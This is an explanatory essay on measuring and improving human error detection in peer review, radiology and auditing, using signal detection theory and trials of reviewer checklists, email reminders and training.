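# Do checklists, incentives and adversarial reviewers help people find more errors?

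## How error detection is measured and where checking fails

Checking means examining someone else's work to find errors. Scientific journals send manuscripts to peer reviewers, researchers in the same field who advise the editor on publication. Auditors examine company accounts, outside security researchers look for faults in software, and AI developers pay raters to judge their systems' output. All of these checkers can miss many errors. When Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, none of the established reviewers who read it found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of the practice.

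Journals, audit firms and software companies have tried to catch more errors with checklists, training, instructions to be skeptical, payment for each error found, colleagues assigned to argue the other side, and second reviewers who work independently of the first. Any of these might raise the number of errors people report, either because checkers have become better at telling flawed work from sound work or because they object more often to both. Telling these explanations apart requires counting false alarms as well as errors caught. It also helps to know at what point in the process errors slip through.

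### Where an error can slip through

An error gets corrected only if the checker looks in the right place, recognises the flaw and reports it, and somebody then acts on the report.

The best evidence on how often each of these fails comes from radiology, because an eye tracker can record where a radiologist looked. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine had radiologists search chest X-rays for lung nodules. They counted a miss as a failure of search if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, and as a failure of recognition if it rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds. If the gaze stayed longer, they assumed the radiologist had picked the nodule out from the background and then wrongly dismissed it, which they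 called a failure of decision. About 30% of the misses were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision, so the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

The distinction between recognition and decision errors is unreliable because it depends on a single cut-off in gaze time. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches for several targets, points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise. "Decision" also covers both a radiologist who misjudges a nodule as harmless and one who has doubts but keeps quiet. The 30% figure for search does not depend on the cut-off, but it would be rash to apply it to manuscripts or accounts, because some errors, such as a missing control group, have no location on the page for a reader to look at.

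People miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory searches that Brunyé and colleagues cite, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of items containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Finding one flaw can also reduce the chance that a reader reports the next. Radiologists long attributed this to "satisfaction of search", meaning that a reader stops looking after finding one lesion. Later experiments by Berbaum and colleagues, which the same review describes, complicate that explanation. Finding one lung nodule did not stop observers from detecting others, but it did change their willingness to report them.

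Reporting an error does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a classification of 182 problem cases at an American teaching hospital. In a few, the problem was poor communication. The radiologist had identified the abnormality, but the report did not make it clear to the treating doctor. Much the same happens when an editor overlooks a peer reviewer's objection.

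The remedies work on different parts of this sequence. Checklists direct where people look, and training mostly affects whether they recognise an error. Instructions to be skeptical mainly affect reporting, because they change how much evidence a checker wants before speaking up, though a suspicious checker may also search for longer. Paying people for each error they find rewards both searching and reporting. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view whatever he or she believes, which should make reporting easier because objecting is part of the job. An independent second reviewer repeats all three steps without seeing the first reviewer's findings. Journals can also bring in outside expertise to recognise errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) covers several remedies, including adding a statistician whose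 main task is to catch misused methods. Editors, managers and developers decide whether to act on a report, and none of these remedies changes that directly.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The standard tools for distinguishing better judgment from a greater willingness to object come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint tones and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. The theory assumes that each item arouses some suspicion in the checker. Flawed items arouse more on average, but some sound items look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The checker objects when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion.

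Two proportions then describe the checker's performance. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the checker reports, which medical papers call sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker reports as wrong, or one minus what medical papers call specificity. A checker who lowers the criterion raises both together. To raise hits without raising false alarms, the checker has to get better at separating the two groups, and this ability is discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"):

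d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations above or below the mean, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0; a tenth of it lies to the left of a point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so z(10%) is −1.28. The value of d′ is therefore the distance between the average suspicion that flawed items arouse and the average that sound items arouse, in standard deviations. At zero the checker cannot tell them apart. The same two numbers give the position of the criterion:

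c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero means the checker leans neither way, a positive c means the checker is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the checker is quick to object.

Suppose a checker catches 50% of errors and objects to 10% of sound items. After a remedy, those rates rise to 70% and 25%. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a checker who reaches 70% with no extra false alarms.

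| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After the remedy | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Same hits, no extra false alarms | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The remedy greatly lowered the checker's criterion for flagging an item, but discrimination, the ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, stayed the same or fell slightly. With no new skill, the original checker could have caught about 73% of errors by accepting false alarms on 25% of sound items. In a batch of 100 items, 10 of them flawed, the remedy catches two more errors and adds 13 or 14 false alarms.

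Simpler measures would have made this look like progress. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the share of correct judgments rises from 70% to 72.5%, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate rises from 40 to 45 percentage points. Stanislaw and Todorov warn against both measures because they mix the ability to tell flawed items from sound ones with the readiness to object.

A shift in criterion can still be useful. If a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary query, a checker should object more readily. Radiologists go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. The right remedy for missed errors depends on whether the criterion or the ability to detect errors has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion.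 This finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite jury research that bears on any instruction to be more skeptical. Different definitions of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for items with and without errors. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no judgments, so a fall in d′ from 1.28 to 1.20 is best read as no change. When checkers give graded ratings instead, researchers can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible cut-off, plot one against the other, and use the area under the curve as the measure. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. When there are few errors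 to find, a checker may find them all, giving a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The common fix is to count half an error as missed.

### Planted errors and live work

A hit rate is the share of existing errors that checkers find. In real work the total number of errors is unknown, because nobody can count the ones that everybody missed. If a journal's reviewers report twice as many errors this year as last, they may have become better at spotting errors or just fussier, or the manuscripts may have got worse.

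Researchers measure error detection by planting known errors in an existing piece of work, sending it to checkers and counting how many each one reports. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper they sent to reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. To test a remedy, researchers randomly assign checkers to receive it or go without, so that only chance separates the groups at the start. They report the difference between the groups with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

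Checkers can notice more errors than they report. Richard Smith, the *BMJ*'s former editor, had cited as proof that peer review fails an experiment in which he planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor deciding whether to publish, but the experiment would have scored her as missing five of the eight errors. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their own reviewers may also have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. Stopping early lowers the hit rate in every group, and it matters most when a remedy changes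 how long people go on listing faults.

A bigger gap is that researchers could not measure false alarms in the *BMJ* trial, because every paper contained planted errors. A reviewer who recommended rejecting every paper without reading it would have been right each time. Without a false-alarm rate, researchers can't calculate d′. They also can't easily estimate that rate from complaints about the passages they left unaltered, since a published paper may well have contained errors before any were planted.

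A better way to measure detection is to plant test cases in people's normal work, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the workload of a hospital breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers when the cases were mixed into their normal work. A test packed with errors therefore probably overstates the share of errors people catch in their normal work, and a paper with 14 planted errors is a good deal worse than those the *BMJ*'s reviewers normally see.

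### Which outcomes come closest to detection

Many studies of checking measure outcomes other than the number of planted errors people find. Some of these outcomes are more closely related to error detection than others, and a remedy may improve one without changing another.

The number of planted errors a reviewer finds is the closest measure of error detection, and also the one on which judges agree best. In the *BMJ* trial, two people independently scored each review. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for the number of major errors reported and 0.65 for the quality of the review.

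The next measure is the number of warning signs a checker lists, for example when researchers give auditors a case file and ask what in it might point to fraud. As in real checking, people have to search for problems and recognise them. But a warning sign is not necessarily an error, and unless the researchers have drawn up an answer key in advance, a padded list will score better than a short, accurate one.

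Quality scores for reviews measure error detection even less directly. The Review Quality Instrument, which Bruce and colleagues describe, has eight items, each scored from 1 to 5. They cover the importance and originality of the research, its methodology, its presentation, how constructive and well supported the reviewer's comments are, the interpretation of the results, and an overall rating. A courteous, well-argued review can score well on most of these items even if it misses a fatal flaw in the research.

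Other trials score the final article, after the authors have revised it. These scores can reflect whether anyone acted on the reviewers' reports, but they mostly measure completeness. The 34-item Manuscript Quality Assessment Instrument measures whether the authors have described their work fully and clearly enough for readers to judge it. It does not rate the quality of the research itself, and authors can describe a badly designed trial in full. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, therefore reports completeness and error detection separately in its review of training for peer reviewers.

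The number of reports filed is the least informative measure of error detection. It is also the easiest figure to get for a company that runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid fault they report in its software. The total depends on how many people are looking and how many faults the software has, and it includes duplicate and mistaken reports. If reports double after the company raises its rewards, it may have attracted better hunters, more hunters, or only more duplicates and mistakes. Counting only valid, distinct reports removes those, but the number of faults that nobody found remains unknown.

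## Checklists for peer reviewers

Some errors are omissions. An article about a medical trial may leave out how patients were chosen to get the new drug, and a reviewer can read every sentence without noticing, because no sentence is wrong. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to remember that the explanation should be there.

A checklist names the things the work should contain, so the reviewer can look for each one rather than rely on memory. This mainly helps with search, since the reviewer goes looking for the method of assigning patients instead of having to notice its absence. It should also help with recognition, because a reviewer can answer "Can you tell whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting?" by looking at the relevant passage, whereas "What is wrong with this paper?" is an open question that requires recall. For the same reason, developers give checklists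 to AI systems that act as judges.

A checklist cannot help reviewers find errors it doesn't cover. Most of the lists that medical journals use are reporting guidelines, which set out what a research article must state. CONSORT covers the results of randomized trials, and SPIRIT covers their protocols, or detailed plans. Both address whether an article or protocol includes the required information. Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* that following CONSORT does not make a study good.

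A checklist may also draw reviewers' attention away from whatever it leaves out. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* that some editors fear reviewers who have to check reporting will comment less on a manuscript's importance, novelty and relevance. None of the studies below measured whether reviewers with a checklist missed more of the errors it didn't cover.

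### Reminding reviewers by email

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested emailing a checklist to reviewers in two randomized trials, one with manuscripts reporting trial results at seven medical journals and one with trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. When the first reviewer accepted an invitation, the researchers randomly assigned the manuscript to the journal's usual practice or to a reminder group, whose reviewers also received an extra email from the editorial office. The email listed and briefly explained ten reporting guideline items that experts considered both important and poorly reported, and asked reviewers to raise any that the manuscript did not cover adequately.

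The CONSORT list included how the researchers had defined their primary outcome (the main result the trial set out to measure), how they had chosen the number of patients, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and what harms occurred. Several items had more than one part. For the number of patients, for example, reviewers had to look for the expected result in each group, the accepted risk of a false positive, the statistical power and sometimes a standard deviation. Two assessors, who did not know which group an article came from, later scored the published versions. They counted an item as adequately reported only if every relevant part was present.

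In the CONSORT trial, 243 of 510 manuscripts were published. Articles in the reminder group reported 69.3% of the ten items adequately, against 66.6% in the control group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In the SPIRIT trial, 178 of 245 protocols were published, and they reported 46.1% of items adequately in the reminder group and 45.6% in the control group, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). The researchers had planned the trials to detect an improvement of at least one item in ten, and both intervals rule that out. The protocols still had room to improve, since they reported fewer than half of the items adequately.

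However, several steps separate a reviewer's search for errors from the published article, and the effect could have disappeared at any of them, including the authors' revision.

Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined the reports that 1,459 reviewers had written on 533 of the manuscripts and found that the email reminder changed what reviewers wrote. On average, at least one reviewer queried 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder and 13.1% without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 11.1). Reviewers mentioned reporting guidelines for 47% of manuscripts in the reminder group and 24% in the control group.

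Ramirez and colleagues report that the 8-point difference shrank to 4.2 points among published manuscripts and to 2.6 points once they counted only the changes that authors made. They attribute part of the drop to rejected manuscripts. But their percentages keep the rejected manuscripts in the denominator, while the original trials scored only published articles, so rejections can't explain why those articles failed to improve. In their counts for published manuscripts alone, reviewers had queried 21% of items with the reminder and 13% without it, almost exactly the same gap as before. The gap was narrower for items that reviewers had queried and the published article reported adequately, which made up 12% of all items with the reminder and 7% without. Authors had dealt adequately with only a little over half of the queries in either group.

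A gain of about 5 points, or half an item in ten, fits inside the confidence intervals of both original trials, so the reminder may have had a small effect that they could not detect. Even this figure could overstate the benefit, because a query about an item that was adequate from the start counted as a success once the article was published. Nobody scored the submitted manuscripts against an independent standard, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the extra queries may reflect better checking or just more querying.

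Reviewers never raised most of the reporting gaps with authors. In the SPIRIT trial, published protocols in the reminder group still reported 54% of the items inadequately, but their reviewers had queried only about 21% of items. Even if every query was justified, the reviewers queried at most about two in five of the gaps. Across both trials, the average reminded reviewer queried 9% of the ten items, or less than one item. The comments don't show whether reviewers never looked, misjudged the passage, or noticed the gap and thought it too minor to raise. Some may never have read the reminder, which came in a separate email because the journals' software could not add the list to the standard instructions for only half of the manuscripts. Another 7% of the reviewers had submitted their reports before the email could be sent.

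Other attempts to prompt reviewers have done no better. Speich and colleagues describe a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received the primary outcome that the authors had entered in a public register. This did not make the outcomes in the published articles match the registered ones more often. One of the trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* also tested suggesting guidelines to reviewers and found no benefit.

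### Requiring an answer on every item

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested an online form called COBPeer. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, most of them doctors, who had never reviewed a manuscript reporting a randomized trial. Each completed a training module, then used the form to assess one manuscript as first submitted to a journal.

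The form covered eight domains from CONSORT, each split into bullet points. For each point, the researcher answered yes or no to whether the information was fully reported, and a single "no" marked the whole domain as incomplete. For a ninth domain, switched outcomes, the researcher compared the primary outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial register. A mismatch matters because authors who change their primary outcome after seeing the data can choose whichever result looks best.

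Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with what the journals' own reviewers had written about the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who extract data from many trials, supplied the correct answers. They marked a domain as incomplete only if the gap would be a real barrier to including the trial in a systematic review. Many of the domains were complete, so the researchers could also count false alarms, which was not possible in the *BMJ* experiment with planted errors.

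The hit and false-alarm rates use the same unit within each comparison. For incomplete reporting the unit is one domain in one manuscript, with 385 incomplete and 567 complete. For switched outcomes it is the manuscript, with 36 switched and 83 not. The counts give the following values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the criterion):

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting, usual review | 20% | 23% | −0.10 | 0.80 |
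| Incomplete reporting, COBPeer | 86% | 39% | 1.34 | −0.40 |
| Switched outcome, usual review | 11% | 2% | 0.76 | 1.60 |
| Switched outcome, COBPeer | 61% | 23% | 1.02 | 0.23 |

The journals' reviewers queried complete domains about as often as incomplete ones, so their comments could not have helped an editor tell which were incomplete. The researchers with the form were far better at telling them apart, but they also flagged many more domains overall. The average manuscript had 3.2 incomplete domains. The researchers found 2.8 of them and wrongly flagged 1.9 complete ones, while the journals' reviewers found 0.6 and wrongly flagged 1.1. Using the form therefore caught about two more real gaps per manuscript and added less than one false alarm.

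The journals' reviewers may have been able to recognise incomplete reporting despite a d′ near zero, because someone who never thinks about a domain will stay silent whether it is complete or not. The form could have produced much of its gain simply by making someone check each domain.

The results for switched outcomes are less impressive. The researchers found 18 more switches than the journals' reviewers but also raised 17 more false alarms, so the share of correct judgments rose only from 71% to 72%. The difference in d′ is too small to trust. The d′ for usual review rests on four hits and two false alarms, and one fewer false alarm would have made it 1.04, slightly above the researchers' 1.02. The criterion clearly changed, as the researchers were much readier to allege a switch. Of their 41 allegations, 22 were right, compared with four of six from usual review. An editor might still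 prefer the longer list, because checking an allegation against the register is much less work than searching every manuscript for switches.

The overall figure for incomplete reporting also hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Hit rate with COBPeer | False-alarm rate with COBPeer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Generating the random sequence | 76% | 15% | 1.8 |
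| Results for each outcome | 94% | 44% | 1.7 |
| Concealing the next assignment | 82% | 28% | 1.5 |
| Definition of outcomes | 95% | 57% | 1.4 |
| Blinding (who knew the treatment) | 57% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Flow of participants | 92% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 0.5 |

The form worked best when the researchers had a simple fact to look for, such as a registration number. On harms, they marked 113 of the 119 manuscripts as incomplete, which produced an excellent hit rate but was almost useless to an editor. Harms and the flow of participants together accounted for nearly half of the false alarms about incomplete reporting. Without those two domains, the false-alarm rate would have been 26% instead of 39%, and the hit rate would still have been 82%.

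Some of these false alarms probably arose because the form required researchers to fail a domain for one missing detail, while the systematic reviewers let minor gaps pass. Chauvin and colleagues sent all 372 false alarms from both groups back to the systematic reviewers, who weren't told which group had raised each one and changed their minds about eight. Few of the false alarms were therefore due to mistakes by the systematic reviewers, though a stricter standard would have counted some of them as hits.

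### Sending an expert's findings to the authors

Chauvin and colleagues studied already published articles, so they couldn't test whether better checking leads to better articles. Blanco and colleagues tested this at *BMJ Open* with 24 manuscripts, randomly assigning half to an extra check. The checker was the study's lead investigator, a doctoral student in statistics who had spent two years working on reporting guidelines.

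All the authors had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist with their manuscript. The expert used it to find where they claimed to have covered each of eight core items, and checked each claim against the text. He then wrote a report on exactly what to add, with examples of good wording, and the editor sent it to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

After revision, manuscripts with the extra check adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. The gain was 1.43 items after adjustment for initial differences (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the expert's group reached the full score. Only one manuscript in the control group had a full score, and it already had that score before revision.

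This is a large effect from a very small trial, and part of it depends on how the researchers treated missing data. The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, which left no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these a score of eight minus its starting score, on the grounds that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. That choice is debatable, but dropping the rejected manuscripts raises the estimate to 1.75 items. The effect vanishes only if every rejected manuscript in the control group would have reached a perfect score and none in the expert's group would have improved, which is implausible given what happened to the other manuscripts.

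Authors acted on the expert's report much more fully than on the queries in the reminder trials. Those who revised their manuscripts added about four-fifths of what had been missing at the start in the expert's group, compared with about a sixth in the control group. Precise requests with examples probably helped. But the trial gives no false-alarm rate, and its score would not have shown whether the expert asked for something the authors had already provided. The main drawback was the time required, which averaged 87 minutes per manuscript.

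### Why the form and the expert did better than the reminder

The reminder's test was harder than COBPeer's, because Speich and colleagues scored published articles while Chauvin and colleagues scored the checking itself. Comparing the review comments is fairer. Reviewers queried 21% of items with the reminder, compared with 13% without it. Researchers using COBPeer flagged 58% of domains, compared with 22% under usual review. The lists and manuscripts differed, but the choice of outcome alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

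The most likely explanation is that COBPeer required reviewers to answer every item. A reviewer can skim an email, and the editor will take the absence of a comment to mean that all is well. This explanation fits the results, because making reviewers look at each domain should improve discrimination most in the domains they had been ignoring. Requiring a yes or no also prevents reviewers from leaving out a gap they think isn't worth mentioning, which lowers their criterion for reporting gaps whether or not they have become better at judging.

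Compulsory answers are not enough, however. Every manuscript in the trial by Blanco and colleagues came with a checklist that its authors had filled in, yet before review the two groups of manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.35 and 4.85 of the eight items. Blanco and colleagues also cite a trial in which asking authors for a completed checklist did not improve their reporting. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) found that building the items into the writing process did not clearly help either. Authors know what they meant and want to get published, so they may tick an item that an outsider would question. It seems that someone with no stake in the answers needs to complete the checklist.

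A checklist may also need someone with time to complete it. The researchers in Chauvin and colleagues' study had volunteered for this one task, and 36 of the 167 who signed up dropped out before finishing, which left the more willing ones. The journals' reviewers had agreed to judge a whole manuscript, and nobody had asked them to go through these domains. Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid reviewers with a heavy workload are reluctant to follow more instructions. If a journal made all its reviewers complete the form, some might tick boxes at random or decline to review. Chauvin and colleagues suggest having junior researchers or journal staff complete it before the experts see the manuscript, but they have not tested that arrangement in a randomized trial.

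The comparison with usual review is uneven in other ways too. Each manuscript had an average of 2.5 ordinary reviewers, and a query from any one of them counted, which raises both hits and false alarms. The sample also included only manuscripts that journals later published, so the count would miss any successes where reviewers spotted the worst gaps and persuaded editors to reject the manuscript.

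All of the COBPeer researchers took the training module, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the form. Their scores during training suggest that it did not make them experts. They got 60% of the exercises right on average, and there was no pass mark. They judged every example on trial registration correctly, but only 41% of those on harms and 32% of those on the flow of participants, the two domains where they later raised the most false alarms. The module may still have taught them how to use the form, but only a trial that gave some reviewers the form without the module could show how much that mattered.

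## Teaching reviewers and auditors what errors look like

A reviewer can read a passage that contains an error and still not notice it. Suppose a manuscript states that every second patient got the new treatment. A reviewer who has studied trials knows that the doctors could predict which treatment the next patient would get, and so could keep sicker patients out of one group. Other reviewers would think the procedure was fair. A checklist can direct any reviewer to the sentence, but those who haven't studied trials will miss the flaw unless the list also explains it.

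Training teaches people what flaws look like, but they have to remember what they learned when they next encounter one, perhaps months later. Medical journals have tried teaching reviewers how to appraise trials, and accounting researchers have tested whether auditors can learn the warning signs of fraud.

### The *BMJ*'s training trial

The main evidence comes from the *BMJ*'s experiment with planted errors. Schroter and colleagues assessed 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzes the errors more fully and covers 607 of them. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. The package used the workshop's materials, and both covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomized trial.

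The reviewers had three test papers to review, all describing randomized trials of ways to organise clinical work, which most reviewers could judge without specialist knowledge. The first paper went out before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in it, a hit rate of 29%, with no notable difference between the groups. The averages for all reviewers were 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Separating the groups gives the following numbers of major errors found:

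| | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, reviewers with the package found 1.00 more major errors than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who went to the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). Reviewers found 24% of the major errors without training and 33% to 35% with it, so trained reviewers still missed about six of the nine. Extra reading time is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Bruce and colleagues report that reviews took an average of 117 minutes with training and 108.5 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

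In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, in which patients are not assigned to groups by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors concerning the context of the study. A day's course on appraising trials may not help much with these errors, since judging context can require knowledge of the field that neither the manuscript nor the course provides.

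Weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages probably overstate how many errors the *BMJ*'s reviewers as a whole would find. Dropping out could also have distorted the comparison between groups. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people who never opened the self-taught package also ignored the second paper. If so, the package's small lead over the workshop may only reflect which reviewers stayed in the trial.

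About four in five participants in each kind of training expected it to improve their reviews, but the researchers wrote that they could not recommend the training they had studied. In the same issue of the journal, *BMJ training for peer reviewers* (Schroter and Groves, 2004) announced free courses in London and a training pack for reviewers.

### Whether the benefit faded

Schroter and colleagues reported that no evidence of a benefit remained by the third paper. Later writers have taken this to mean that reviewers forgot what they had learned. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a synthesis of research on grant review, therefore suggests repeated sessions or a longer course.

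The numbers are only weak evidence that trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. Both trained groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second. Their lead over the control group narrowed because the control group improved more, from 2.13 to 2.71. The third paper may have been easier, in which case trained reviewers could have forgotten some of the course and still found more errors. But the control group may also have learned from practice, having already reviewed two similar papers. The control group's review quality scores also rose slightly.

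It isn't clear that the gap narrowed. The package's advantage fell from 1.00 errors to 0.66, but the later figure is just inside the confidence interval for the second paper and has its own margin of error. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons, but that doesn't necessarily mean the effect shrank.

Another analysis, apparently of the same data, does find a benefit. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Hesselberg and colleagues, estimates that training helps reviewers find 0.55 more errors out of nine (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). The estimate comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, in which the trained reviewers found 3.25 errors on average and the others 2.7. These averages match the results for the *BMJ*'s third paper if the package and workshop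 groups are combined, and are far from the results for the second. The number of reviewers also fits, since *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of the *BMJ*'s test papers.

If that match is right, Cochrane's figure describes the late effect of training, and the early effect was closer to 0.9 errors. The reviewers probably kept at least part of the gain. Cochrane rates the certainty of its estimate as low, so the true effect could be quite different.

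### Whether trained reviewers were better or only stricter

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The groups had recommended rejection at similar rates on the first paper. On the second, 92% of the package group recommended it, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the control group. On the third, the package group still recommended rejection more often than the control group (91% versus 74%).

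Since every test paper deserved to be rejected, reviewers who had merely become harsher would also have been right more often. They could also have found more errors without getting better at telling errors from sound passages. Reporting errors on weaker suspicion could be enough to raise a reviewer's hit rate from 24% to 35%. If that reviewer had objected to 10% of sound passages before the training, they would object to about 17% afterward. Without a false-alarm rate from the *BMJ* trial, we can't rule this out.

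One result suggests that the package group may have become more willing to reject papers. Between the second paper and the third, the group's lead in errors found fell by about a third, while its lead in recommendations to reject stayed at 16 or 17 percentage points. The reviewers may have lost some of their skill at finding errors but remained as strict, though the drop in their lead could also be due to chance.

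Another, more favourable explanation is that reviewers became better at judging how much an error matters. One decisive flaw is enough to recommend rejection, so a reviewer who learns that biased randomization can ruin a trial will reject more papers without finding any more errors in them. The link between spotting biased randomization and recommending rejection is consistent with this, although a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may also search harder for reasons.

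The rise in rejections may therefore reflect a lower threshold for objecting, but it does not establish one. To find out, researchers could give each reviewer a random mix of altered and unaltered passages and count how often trained and untrained reviewers object to each version of the same passage. If training helps reviewers recognize errors, it should increase objections to the altered version much more than objections to the original.

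### Courses judged by the quality of the review

Cochrane's overall conclusion is less favourable than its estimate for error detection. From ten randomized trials covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that training may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of peer review. They define training broadly, and two of the ten trials appear to be those that tested email reminders about CONSORT and SPIRIT, since the 421 manuscripts in the two match the number of articles published in the reminder trials. Two other trials concerned grant reviewers and measured how closely they agreed with one another, which doesn't show whether they found errors, because reviewers who agree can all miss the same one.

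Only one of the ten trials contributed an estimate of how many errors reviewers found. Most of the others had editors or other readers rate the reviews. In Cochrane's analysis of the *BMJ* trial, the same 418 reviewers found more errors after training, but their quality scores were only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group's (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.33). A reader who saw only the quality scores would have concluded that the training probably did nothing.

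The other trials of training for journal reviewers mostly come from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which tested feedback, workshops and mentoring. Bruce and colleagues combined trials from this journal and the *BMJ*, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on review quality. The results varied considerably between trials, so some programmes may have worked better than the average.

One of the more thorough programmes was the four-hour workshop described in *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers*. People reviewed a sample manuscript in advance, then discussed its flaws and one another's reviews. This is close to what someone would design to teach people to recognise errors. But the researchers judged the workshop by editors' ratings of later reviews, on a scale from 1 to 5, so a reviewer who began to spot serious flaws would score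 higher only if the editor noticed and gave credit for it.

Longer courses have the same measurement problem. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* describes a course of about 18 weeks for doctoral students in Berlin, 80 of whom joined the study. It included 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of small workshops, where students and experienced mentors reviewed manuscripts under consideration at the *BMJ*. Two *BMJ* editors rated the students' reviews before and after the course. The study had no untrained group, so any improvement could have come from practice alone.

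Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. This could be because recognising flaws takes years to learn, or because people who choose to study statistics were more careful readers to begin with.

### Half an hour on fraud

Recognizing problems is harder for auditors than for reviewers, because most auditors have little or no direct experience of fraud. Reviewers see badly designed studies fairly often, but an auditor can work for years without knowingly seeing falsified accounts.

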